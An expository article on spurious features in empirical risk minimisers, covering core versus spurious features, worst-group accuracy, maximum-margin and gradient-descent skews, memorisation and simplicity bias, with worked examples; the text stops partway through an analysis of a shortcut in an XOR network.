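# Spurious features in empirical risk minimisers, and the effect of training the feature extractor separately

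## Risk, features and classifiers: the concepts needed

A spurious feature is a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data, but whose relation to the label changes or disappears when the model is put to use. Models often rely on such features, and their accuracy can drop sharply once the correlation breaks. The usual training method picks the model with the lowest average error on a set of labelled examples, a criterion that doesn't take into account whether a correlation will last.

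The problem has many names. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names it after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Other researchers write of shortcuts or confounders, often without defining them precisely, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says this is partly why the literature is fragmented.

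The standard illustration is a classifier that must tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use it as a thought experiment in which a network reaches low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, then fails on cows at the beach. The example comes from an experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea.

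Their systematic test used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A classifier of 15 kinds of animal misclassified 19% of images from locations it had trained on and 41% of images from new locations. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The scenery outside the crop therefore does not fully explain the difference, and lighting also varies between sites.

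### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

Write x for a photograph and y for its label, with y = 1 for a cow and y = 0 for a camel. A predictor f turns x into a number f(x) between 0 and 1, its confidence that the animal is a cow. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores how far that number is from the label. Two losses matter here:

- squared loss: (f(x) − y)²
- log loss, or cross-entropy: −y log f(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))

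The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a stated distribution P of photographs and labels:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody has access to P itself. What a researcher can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor with the lowest R̂, with no other term in the objective. The true risk minimiser, f\*, is the predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution itself. "True" means only that the risk is measured on this distribution rather than on a finite sample from it. The best predictor for the deployment distribution may be a different function.

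Both losses allow an exact description of f\*. Fix a photograph x and let m(x) = E[y | x], the average label among all cases that look exactly like x. For any prediction f(x), the expected squared loss at x splits in two:

E[(f(x) − y)² | x] = (f(x) − m(x))² + Var(y | x).

The variance term does not depend on f, so the best choice is f(x) = m(x), the conditional mean of the label. Averaging over x then gives the excess risk, which is the risk of f minus the risk of the true risk minimiser:

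R(f) − R(f\*) = E[(f(x) − f\*(x))²].

Under squared loss, excess risk is the mean squared distance between the two predictors. Since y takes only the values 0 and 1, m(x) is also the conditional probability of a cow given x, so the expected log loss at x is −m log f − (1 − m) log(1 − f). Its derivative with respect to f is −m/f + (1 − m)/(1 − f), which equals zero only at f = m, so both losses have the same minimiser. They penalise errors differently, since log loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty.

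Suppose half the training photographs show cows and half show camels, nine in ten cows stand on grass, nine in ten camels stand on sand, and the predictor receives only the background. The true risk minimiser outputs 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand, and its squared-loss risk is 0.09. If nine in ten cows instead stand on sand and nine in ten camels on grass, the same predictor's risk rises to 0.73. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 in both cases.

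### Core, spurious and label-irrelevant features

A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds both in training and at deployment. In the example, the animal's shape is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. A label-irrelevant feature is statistically independent of the label even in training, as the tilt of the camera might be. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call such a variable n a nuisance, defined by the condition I(y; n) = 0. I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

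Whether a feature is label-irrelevant depends only on the training distribution, but whether it is spurious also depends on a second distribution, often one that nobody has sampled yet. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. They add that data from several sources can reveal such a correlation. For example, if 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) formalise the idea in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They define core features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all admissible distributions, and spurious features as the rest.

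Some definitions are less careful. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, that would make the attribute label-irrelevant, and a model could gain nothing in training by using it. Yet the same survey explains reliance on spurious attributes by their strong correlation with the label. The definition in terms of stability avoids this contradiction. It also agrees with *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2026), a later survey with the same first author, which calls features spurious because their correlations tend to change when the data distribution shifts.

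A further distinction concerns what the spurious feature adds to the core ones. Let s be the shape and b the background. The conditional mutual information

I(b; y | s) = H(y | s) − H(y | s, b)

compares two uncertainties, with H standing for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is what remains unknown about the animal once the shape is known. The second is what remains unknown once the background is known as well. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, speaks of direct influence when this difference is positive, so that the spurious feature still carries information about the label after the core features are known. When the difference is zero he speaks of screening: the spurious feature is correlated with the label but adds nothing to the core features.

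Whether the background has direct influence depends on how reliably the shape identifies the animal. Suppose the proportions above still hold, but the photographs are blurred, so that the visible shape indicates the right animal only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. The initial uncertainty about the animal is 1 bit. The background alone removes 0.53 bits. Once the blurred shape is known, the background still removes 0.36 bits of the remaining uncertainty, so its influence is direct. It is also strong enough to outweigh the shape, since a cow-shaped animal on sand has only a 31% probability of being a cow. With sharp photographs, the shape determines the animal and I(b; y | s) drops to zero, although cows stand on grass as often as before.

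Rajput proves that, for a linear model with Gaussian variables, any true risk minimiser keeps some sensitivity to the spurious feature under direct influence. The theorem does not cover screening. A chest X-ray classifier trained on data where scanner artefacts correlate with the diagnosis looks like a case of direct influence, but Rajput treats such examples as hypotheses until someone shows that the condition holds.

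Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of these correlations in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. The label may generate the feature, a hidden common cause may act on both, or the way people select examples may favour those in which feature and label agree. The correlation between cows and grass comes from selection, at least in Arjovsky and colleagues' account.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

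Crossing two animals with two backgrounds gives four groups of photographs. The spurious feature, the background, agrees with the label in the majority groups (cows on grass and camels on sand) and disagrees with it in the minority groups (cows on sand and camels on grass). With the proportions used above, a classifier that looks only at the background is right on 90% of photographs but wrong on every minority example. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst, so for this classifier it is 0%.

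Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on two image datasets still in common use. Waterbirds, which they built, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, although each kind appears mostly on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, in which the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men, the smallest group, account for 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.

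| ERM accuracy on new images | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |

These figures come from ResNet50, a standard image network, which Sagawa and colleagues trained to fit the data almost perfectly, with a training accuracy of at least 99.9% even on the worst group. The network classified nearly all of the rare training examples correctly, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new ones.

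Worst-group accuracy can miss failures because it covers only the groups that a researcher has thought to define. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the make-up of the minority groups, for example the mix of bird species within a group. One method's score then fell by about 34.7%, though it had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data. The paper also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, which is sensible because the smallest training group has 56 members and a few wrong labels could matter.

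### Extractor and head

Most modern classifiers have two parts:

f(x) = h(φ(x)).

The feature extractor φ, also called the encoder, turns the input x into a vector of numbers, its representation φ(x). The head h turns that vector into a prediction. It is usually linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the numbers and adds a constant. For log loss, it then converts the result into a probability. The word "feature" can mean either a property of the photograph, such as shape or background, or a coordinate of φ(x). Any one coordinate may encode the shape, the background, a blend of the two, or neither.

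Joint training minimises the empirical risk over φ and h together, so prediction errors also change the extractor. Separate training fits the extractor first, with its own data or its own objective, and then fits the head on the frozen features. For example, Grunenwald and colleagues use DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and train only a linear head. Last-layer retraining, a similar method, starts from a fully trained network and refits only the head, usually on data balanced across groups.

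### Three gaps between a trained model and the best deployment predictor

A trained model can fall short of the best predictor for deployment for three reasons. The best predictor for the training distribution may not be the best one for deployment, the sample and the optimiser may not yield that predictor, or the feature extractor may have lost or mixed information that the head needs. These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies.

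More data from the training distribution does not help when that distribution is the wrong target. With blurred photographs, f\* itself labels a cow on sand as a camel, and a larger sample only brings the model closer to f\*. Grunenwald and colleagues demonstrate the problem fairly cleanly on text, using the same features and trainable weights throughout and changing only the objective. They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a classifier that is not optimal in every training environment at once. In all nine of their configurations, the invariant method lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on the training distribution and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points where the shortcut was reversed. The size of the gains is a poor guide to ordinary deployment, because they designed the shortcuts and reversed them completely. The trade-off itself is to be expected when two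 distributions have different best predictors.

A trained model can also miss the target f\* under screening, when f\* does not use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues built a digit-recognition task in which the core features separated the two classes perfectly, and added a two-valued "background colour". They tested a maximum-margin classifier (the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the classes) on data with the colour correlation reversed, and its accuracy fell steadily as the correlation in the training data grew stronger. Label-irrelevant features can also enter a model because the training sample is finite. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a stylised model in which the predictor is restricted to combinations of its training examples, and shows that if such a predictor is calibrated, it must include a component along nuisance directions that do not predict the label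 of a new example.

The extractor sets a limit of its own. By the data processing inequality, which Achille and Soatto use throughout, applying a function to the input cannot create information about the label:

I(φ(x); y) ≤ I(x; y).

The representation is sufficient for the label when the two sides are equal, but if the left side is smaller, no head can recover the difference. Discarding some information can be useful. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that in the cow and camel problem an extractor might remove the background colour, and a head on top of it could not then rely on that colour. An extractor that kept the colour and dropped the shape would leave the head unable to use the shape.

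Mixing is harder to spot, because a representation can be sufficient and still be of little use to a linear head. Let the shape be s = +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background be b = +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Suppose the extractor outputs b and the product s·b, which records whether shape and background agree. Multiplying these two numbers recovers s, so no information about the shape is lost. But a linear head cannot multiply its inputs, and no weighted sum of these two classifies all four groups correctly. With the balanced classes and nine-in-ten proportions used above, the least-squares linear head gives the product no weight and predicts from the background alone. Joint training could change φ in response to the resulting errors, but separate training keeps φ fixed while the head is fitted.

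## Why linear classifiers use a spurious feature they do not need

The true risk minimiser uses the background only when photographs are blurred, yet classifiers trained on sharp photographs can still rely on it. The reasons are well understood for linear classifiers, because researchers know which of the many error-free solutions gradient descent approaches.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Cows have the label y = +1 and camels y = −1. A linear classifier computes w·x + b and predicts the sign of the result. The training data are linearly separable if some choice of w and b gives the correct sign for every training example, and there are usually many such choices if there is one.

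The margin of an example is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖, its distance from the decision boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. The maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. Multiplying w and b by a constant leaves the boundary where it was, so one can fix the smallest value of y(w·x + b) at 1 and look for the shortest w:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

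Each example is a constraint in this problem, so a thousand copies of one photograph have the same effect as one. But the size of a feature matters a great deal, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce a given output.

The usual training objective has no explicit margin term. For labels of ±1, the log loss of a linear classifier is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). No finite w minimises it on separable data, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and their direction is what matters. For a confidently correct example the loss is close to exp(−y(w·x + b)), so an example with output 10 has about 150 times less influence on the gradient than one with output 5. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and each step pushes the boundary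 away from them.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that other optimisers may maximise a margin measured in a different norm. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) states that the result also extends to stochastic gradient methods, which use a few examples at a time. Neural networks show a similar tendency. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Lyu and Li in which the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing during training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs).

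### A task that should be easy

To find out why such classifiers fail, Nagarajan and colleagues first removed the obvious explanations. They call a task easy to learn if it meets five constraints:

- The core features predict the label perfectly in every environment. This excludes cases like the blurred photographs.
- The core features have the same distribution everywhere. Otherwise a classifier could fail simply because the animals at deployment were harder to recognise.
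- Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent. Knowing that a photograph shows a camel, one learns nothing about its exact shape from the background.
- In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, +B and −B. With many spurious features, a classifier could add up their weak signals and separate the training data that way.
- The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, or a rotation of them. If one coordinate held the sum of both, a classifier could not use its core part without also taking in the spurious part.

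The simplest such task has one core feature, x_c = y, and one spurious feature, x_s, which equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. All the data lie on four points, corresponding to cows and camels on grass and sand. The constraints are

w_c + B·w_s ≥ 1 for the majority and w_c − B·w_s ≥ 1 for the minority.

Adding them gives w_c ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight, even if 99.9% of cows stand on grass, as long as the training set contains at least one exception of each kind. A strong correlation alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

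### Geometric skew

Unlike the four points, each new real photograph has details of its own. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect on a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They turned each image into 50,000 random features and fitted maximum-margin classifiers to training sets of up to 6,400 images. They found that ‖w‖ grew with the number of images, as it also did for two CIFAR-10 classes. They do not explain this growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

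Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Let w_min be the shortest vector that does the same for the minority examples alone. Because the minority is small, w_min is usually much shorter than w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. It lets a classifier keep its weight vector shorter by using the background to classify the majority.

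With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and B = 1, their first theorem states, in its informal version, that the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

The lower bound comes from comparing the maximum-margin classifier with one that gives the background a weight of 1 and the core features the weights 2w_min. With these weights, a minority example gets at least 2 from its core features and −1 from the background, for a total of at least 1. A majority example gets 1 from the background, and its total is also at least 1 provided w_min does not put it on the wrong side, which the full theorem requires. This classifier has norm √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), and the maximum-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm.

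Now take the maximum-margin classifier itself. If its background weight is w_s, between 0 and 1, its core features must supply at least 1 − w_s on every example, which requires a norm of (1 − w_s)‖w_all‖. Combining the two facts gives

w_s ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²)/‖w_all‖.

When the norms are large, the right-hand side is close to 1 − 2r, which is stronger than the informal statement.

On minority examples, the core features must contribute at least 1 + w_s to the margin to overcome the background, which requires core weights with a norm of at least (1 + w_s)‖w_min‖. The norm of the whole classifier is at most ‖w_all‖, which gives the upper bound w_s ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

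As the correlation strengthens and the minority shrinks, r approaches zero and the lower bound on w_s approaches 1. At that weight, reversing the background changes an example's output by 2, enough to turn 1 into −1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces w_s towards zero. Nagarajan and colleagues did not intend the bounds to be numerically tight, and the informal lower bound is positive only when r is below a quarter.

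### A worked example with 90 majority and 10 minority points

A small example shows how details peculiar to single photographs create the skew. The training set has 100 points, 90 in the majority and 10 in the minority, with cows and camels equally common in each group. Every point has a spurious feature of size 1, a perfectly predictive core feature of size k, and a noise direction of length 1 that no other point shares. The noise direction represents the details peculiar to that photograph, such as the arrangement of its clouds.

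Let c be the core feature's contribution to the correct output and s the spurious feature's. The core weight is then c/k and the spurious weight is s. Each point's noise direction supplies whatever is missing from an output of 1: 1 − c − s for a majority point and 1 − c + s for a minority point. The maximum-margin classifier therefore minimises

c²/k² + s² + 90(1 − c − s)² + 10(1 − c + s)².

For k = 0.1, setting both derivatives to zero gives 200c + 80s = 100 and 80c + 101s = 80. A new photograph has its own noise direction, for which the classifier has learned no weight, so the classifier's output depends only on c and s.

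| Size of core feature | Core contribution c | Spurious contribution s | Output on new majority points (c + s) | Output on new minority points (c − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With the small core feature, the classifier gets all 100 training points right and every new minority point wrong. The noise directions contribute 1.31 to the output on minority training points but only 0.15 on majority points, so the classifier has memorised the minority training points. The core contribution is larger than the spurious one once k exceeds about 0.15. Without any noise directions, c = 1 and s = 0 for any k, as in the four-point result.

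The theorem is broadly correct in both cases. With k = 0.1, separating the ten minority points without the background requires a norm of 3.0, while separating all 100 requires 7.1. The bounds derived above place s between 0.14 and 1.35. With k = 1, the two norms are 0.95 and 0.995, so s is at most 0.04.

Because of the term c²/k², a core feature of size 0.1 adds 100 times as much to the squared norm as a spurious feature of size 1 that makes the same contribution. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) states the general rule that the maximum-margin classifier tends towards directions in which the training features vary most, even if other directions would separate the classes better after rescaling. The paper's remedy is to whiten the features before fitting the classifier, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. A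 linear head may therefore use the shape if the feature extractor stores it in large numbers, but not if it stores the same information in small ones.

### Tests of the geometric explanation on neural networks

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for geometric skew in image networks, where the theorem does not strictly apply. In one experiment, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs. Half of the training images had the line pattern that matched their class, and the rest had one of the other nine patterns. When the correlation no longer held, a ResNet lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy. They attribute the loss to the same growth in norm, since the network's weights had to move further from their starting values to fit larger training sets.

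Another experiment, with a cleaner control, added a line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy fell by at least 27%. The line carried no information about the label, but it shared its channel with a faint copy of the photograph, and the network used that channel. When the photograph was removed from the channel, leaving only the line, changing the brightness no longer hurt accuracy. This supports the paper's claim that the damage came from core and spurious features sharing coordinates, which the fifth constraint rules out.

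Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. A ResNet still lost at least 20% of its accuracy when every test image was green. They trace the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. So even when a feature looks unrelated to the label, the network's input values can contain a correlation that a person would not see.

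### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier as training continues indefinitely, but real training stops. Nagarajan and colleagues' second mechanism concerns the reliance on the spurious feature that remains when it does. This reliance appears even on the four points, where there is no geometric skew.

They analyse the exponential loss exp(−y(w·x)), which behaves much like logistic loss, and let the step size shrink towards zero so that training time t becomes continuous. With B = 1 and both weights starting at zero, the weights can be written down exactly:

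w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

At the start every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights in the direction of the average of y·x over the data. With p = 0.9, this average is 1 for the core feature and 0.8 for the spurious one, so the spurious feature also gains weight in the early steps. Later, the minority examples have larger losses and slow the growth of the spurious weight w_s, but by then all gradients are shrinking.

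The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight, w_s/w_c, is 0.46 at t = 10, 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The spurious weight keeps rising towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. Its relative importance falls only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically.

The second theorem extends this to any easy task in which majority and minority examples have identically distributed core features. Up to constant factors, and for large t, it bounds the ratio of the spurious output to the core output from both sides:

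ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ≤ w_s·B / |w_c·x_c| ≤ ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Here w_c and x_c may be vectors. Both bounds are zero when p = 0.5 and grow with p, so the effect of a stronger correlation takes longer to fade.

This skew is weaker than the geometric one in that reversing the background alone causes no errors, because w_c always exceeds w_s on the four points. Errors begin when the background also becomes more intense at deployment. At t = 1,000, it must be about six times as intense.

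Testing the effect on its own requires data with one skew and not the other. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the images in the first copy until they outnumbered those in the second by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no constraints, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same, and any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from how training proceeds.

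A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable when trained on the duplicated data. The test varied both the size of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label, as the four-point analysis suggests a test should. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on only 5,000 distinct images and was not very accurate overall, so this result is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in practice.

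The upper bounds show that linear classifiers on easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent, but the bounds do not cover networks that learn their own features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), for instance, a two-layer network learns a linear shortcut that eventually suppresses a more complex core feature.

### Model size and memorisation

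The noise directions in the worked example are a simple form of over-parameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than the model needs to fit its training data perfectly. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed that enlarging a model past this point could raise its test error on minority groups while lowering its average error. Simulations and experiments on two image datasets suggested that this effect depends on the relative sizes of the groups and the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious feature. In the paper's linear analysis, the model is biased towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. Using the background requires memorising only the minority, whereas using a noisy core feature may require memorising exceptions throughout the data.

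Their most surprising result was that giving minority examples more weight in the loss failed in large models, but discarding majority examples until the groups were balanced worked. The worked example suggests why. Weighting the loss doesn't change the constraints, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Discarding 80 of the 90 majority points does change the constraints. For k = 0.1 the solution becomes c = 0.17 and s = 0, and the classifier gets every new point right after training on a fifth of the data. The drawback is that the core contribution is smaller, which would leave less room for error in a real dataset with noisier features.

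Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, separate the effect of memorisation from that of the spurious correlation. They simulated a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was scaled up by a factor of five, alongside a smaller core feature that predicted the label reliably. Without noise specific to individual examples, the model learned the spurious feature first but later shifted to the core feature, because it had no other way to fit the minority of examples where the spurious feature disagreed with the label. With such noise, it memorised the minority examples and kept using the spurious feature.

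The theorem describes the same two outcomes for a linear model as the sample grows and the penalty on its weights approaches zero. Without example-specific noise, the classifier relies only on the core feature. With enough noise dimensions and a large enough spurious feature, its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature almost everywhere. The worked example is a reason not to generalise too far from this result, because both of its versions allow complete memorisation, but the classifier relies on the spurious feature only when the core feature is small relative to the noise.

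Bayat and colleagues also found signs of memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. For each training image, they estimated how much training on it raised the model's confidence in its correct label. These scores were higher for minority images, such as waterbirds on land, than for majority ones. They then changed the training objective to give more weight to examples that a model would misclassify if they were held out of training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4% and from 95.6% to 92.4% respectively. The memorisation scores fell too. But the new objective also directly gives minority examples more weight, so the gains do not prove that memorisation caused the low worst-group accuracy.

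### Label noise

Wrong labels give a model more to memorise. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, study a linear model with core and spurious features, and with enough nuisance features to fit any set of labels. They compare the norms of two classifiers, one that uses core and nuisance features and one that uses spurious and nuisance features.

Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share γ of n examples, and a share η of all labels is flipped at random. The core classifier must memorise the ηn flipped examples. The spurious classifier must memorise the majority examples whose labels were flipped and the minority examples whose labels were not, a total of [γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]n. The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). If C is the average cost of memorising an example, the theorem states that the core classifier has the larger norm, with high probability,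 when

‖core weights‖² − ‖spurious weights‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

The left side is the extra norm needed to use the core features. The right side is the saving in memorisation, which grows with more data and shrinks as the correlation becomes stronger or the labels noisier. The worked example shows the same effect of more data. With k = 0.1 and ten times as many points in each group, the core contribution rises to 0.78, the spurious one falls to 0.17, and the classifier gets new minority points right.

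Qiao and Low simulated 1,000 examples with a 99% spurious correlation and 3,000 nuisance features. Without label noise, the model was almost perfect on minority groups. As they flipped more of the labels, up to a quarter, error rose much faster on minority groups than on majority groups.

The theorem compares two pure strategies, but the actual maximum-margin classifier can mix them. In the 90/10 example, flipping a share η of the labels in each group multiplies both c and s by 1 − 2η, so their ratio stays the same. Label noise therefore does not shift every over-parameterised classifier towards the spurious feature. The classifier here already relies partly on each point's noise direction to fit that point, so flipping a label changes how much it memorises but not the balance between the two shared features.

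The results on real images are also ambiguous. With 10% label noise and group information available to every method, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. Methods designed to find stable features, which had resisted noise well on a synthetic colour task, did no better overall. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, fell from 87.0% to 58.8% on Waterbirds. A fall in accuracy does not show how much of the damage came from the spurious feature. Qiao and Low also conjecture that this failure is less pronounced in practice, because pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less opportunity to memorise.

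### Regularisation and covariance in linear regression

The trade-off between large and small features also appears when a model has an explicit penalty on its weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ridge regression, which minimises squared loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖². To measure reliance on the spurious features, they keep those features fixed, replace the core features with an independent draw, and compute the covariance 𝒞 between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the spurious features.

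With many features and examples, this covariance is close to

𝒞 = θ\*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ\*.

Σ is the covariance matrix of all the features. The vector θ\* holds the true weights, which are zero for spurious features, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number τ is an effective penalty that depends on λ, the sample size and Σ. The product (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ\* gives the weights ridge regression learns on average, and Σθ\* gives each feature's covariance with the label. The formula therefore multiplies each learned spurious weight by that feature's covariance with the label and adds up the results. Without regularisation, τ is zero, the learned weights equal θ\* on average, and the spurious dependence is zero.

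The 90/10 example fits this formula exactly. Its objective consists of squared errors plus a penalty on the core and spurious weights, so the noise directions have turned a maximum-margin problem into ridge regression. Dividing by the 100 examples gives τ = 0.01. The spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and for a core feature of size k the formula becomes

𝒞 = 0.64τ / (τ² + (1 + k²)τ + 0.36k²).

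At τ = 0.01 this equals 0.46 for k = 0.1 and 0.02 for k = 1. Both values are 0.8 times the spurious contributions found earlier. For the small core feature, 𝒞 rises to a peak of 0.57 at τ = 0.06 and then declines, because a very strong penalty suppresses every weight. A moderate penalty can thus increase reliance on a spurious feature by discouraging the large weight that the smaller core feature needs.

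Bombari and Mondelli extend the analysis to over-parameterised models built on random nonlinear features, which behave like regularised linear regression. They also prove a trade-off between 𝒞 and test loss on the training distribution, so some spurious dependence can lower that loss. In the 90/10 example with k = 0.1, the classifier that uses both features has an expected squared error of 0.19 on new points from the training distribution. Fixing the spurious weight at zero and refitting the rest raises the error to 0.25. However, the refitted classifier gets every new point right, while the one that uses both features misclassifies the 10% in the minority.

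## Which features neural networks learn first, and why they keep useless ones

A linear classifier can only weight the features it receives, whereas a network trained end to end also learns the features themselves. It learns some much faster than others, and features learned early can slow down later ones. Even with unlimited data, networks with nonlinear neurons can also learn features irrelevant to the label that a linear model would ignore.

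### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple features before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of this bias and introduced a "domino" dataset for testing it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extended the dataset to ten classes. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a colour photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit agrees with that label in 90% of the training images.

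Later experiments support the claim about the order of learning. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they checked its outputs on photographs of landbirds on land, on the bird alone, and on the background alone. The outputs for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird.

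However, Barsbey and colleagues point out that "simple" has no standard definition. Without one, the claim that networks learn simple features first risks becoming circular, since one can call whatever the network learned first simple. A network may also learn a feature first but no longer rely on it at the end of training. Both problems are easier to handle in an artificial task, where the complexity of each feature is known in advance.

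### How a shortcut holds back the XOR feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses such a task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. Neither number on its own carries any information about the label. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability p. The rest are random. Since x₁ and x₂ determine the label completely, the true risk minimiser has no use for x₃, and the task is a case of screening.

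The network has m neurons in one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

Each neuron computes a weighted sum wⱼ·x and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active when its sum is positive. Four such neurons can compute the label exactly, as ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|). Stochastic gradient descent adjusts both a and w to reduce the logistic loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise the minority, and any reliance on the shortcut must have another cause.

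The shortcut's advantage appears in the first few steps. As in the linear model, the examples start with about equal losses, so each step changes a neuron's weights by ηa times the batch average of y·x, with examples on which the neuron is inactive counted as zero. For the shortcut feature, y·x₃ averages 2p − 1, and the neuron is active on about half the examples. Its shortcut weight therefore changes by about ηa(p − ½) per step, whatever weights the neuron started with.

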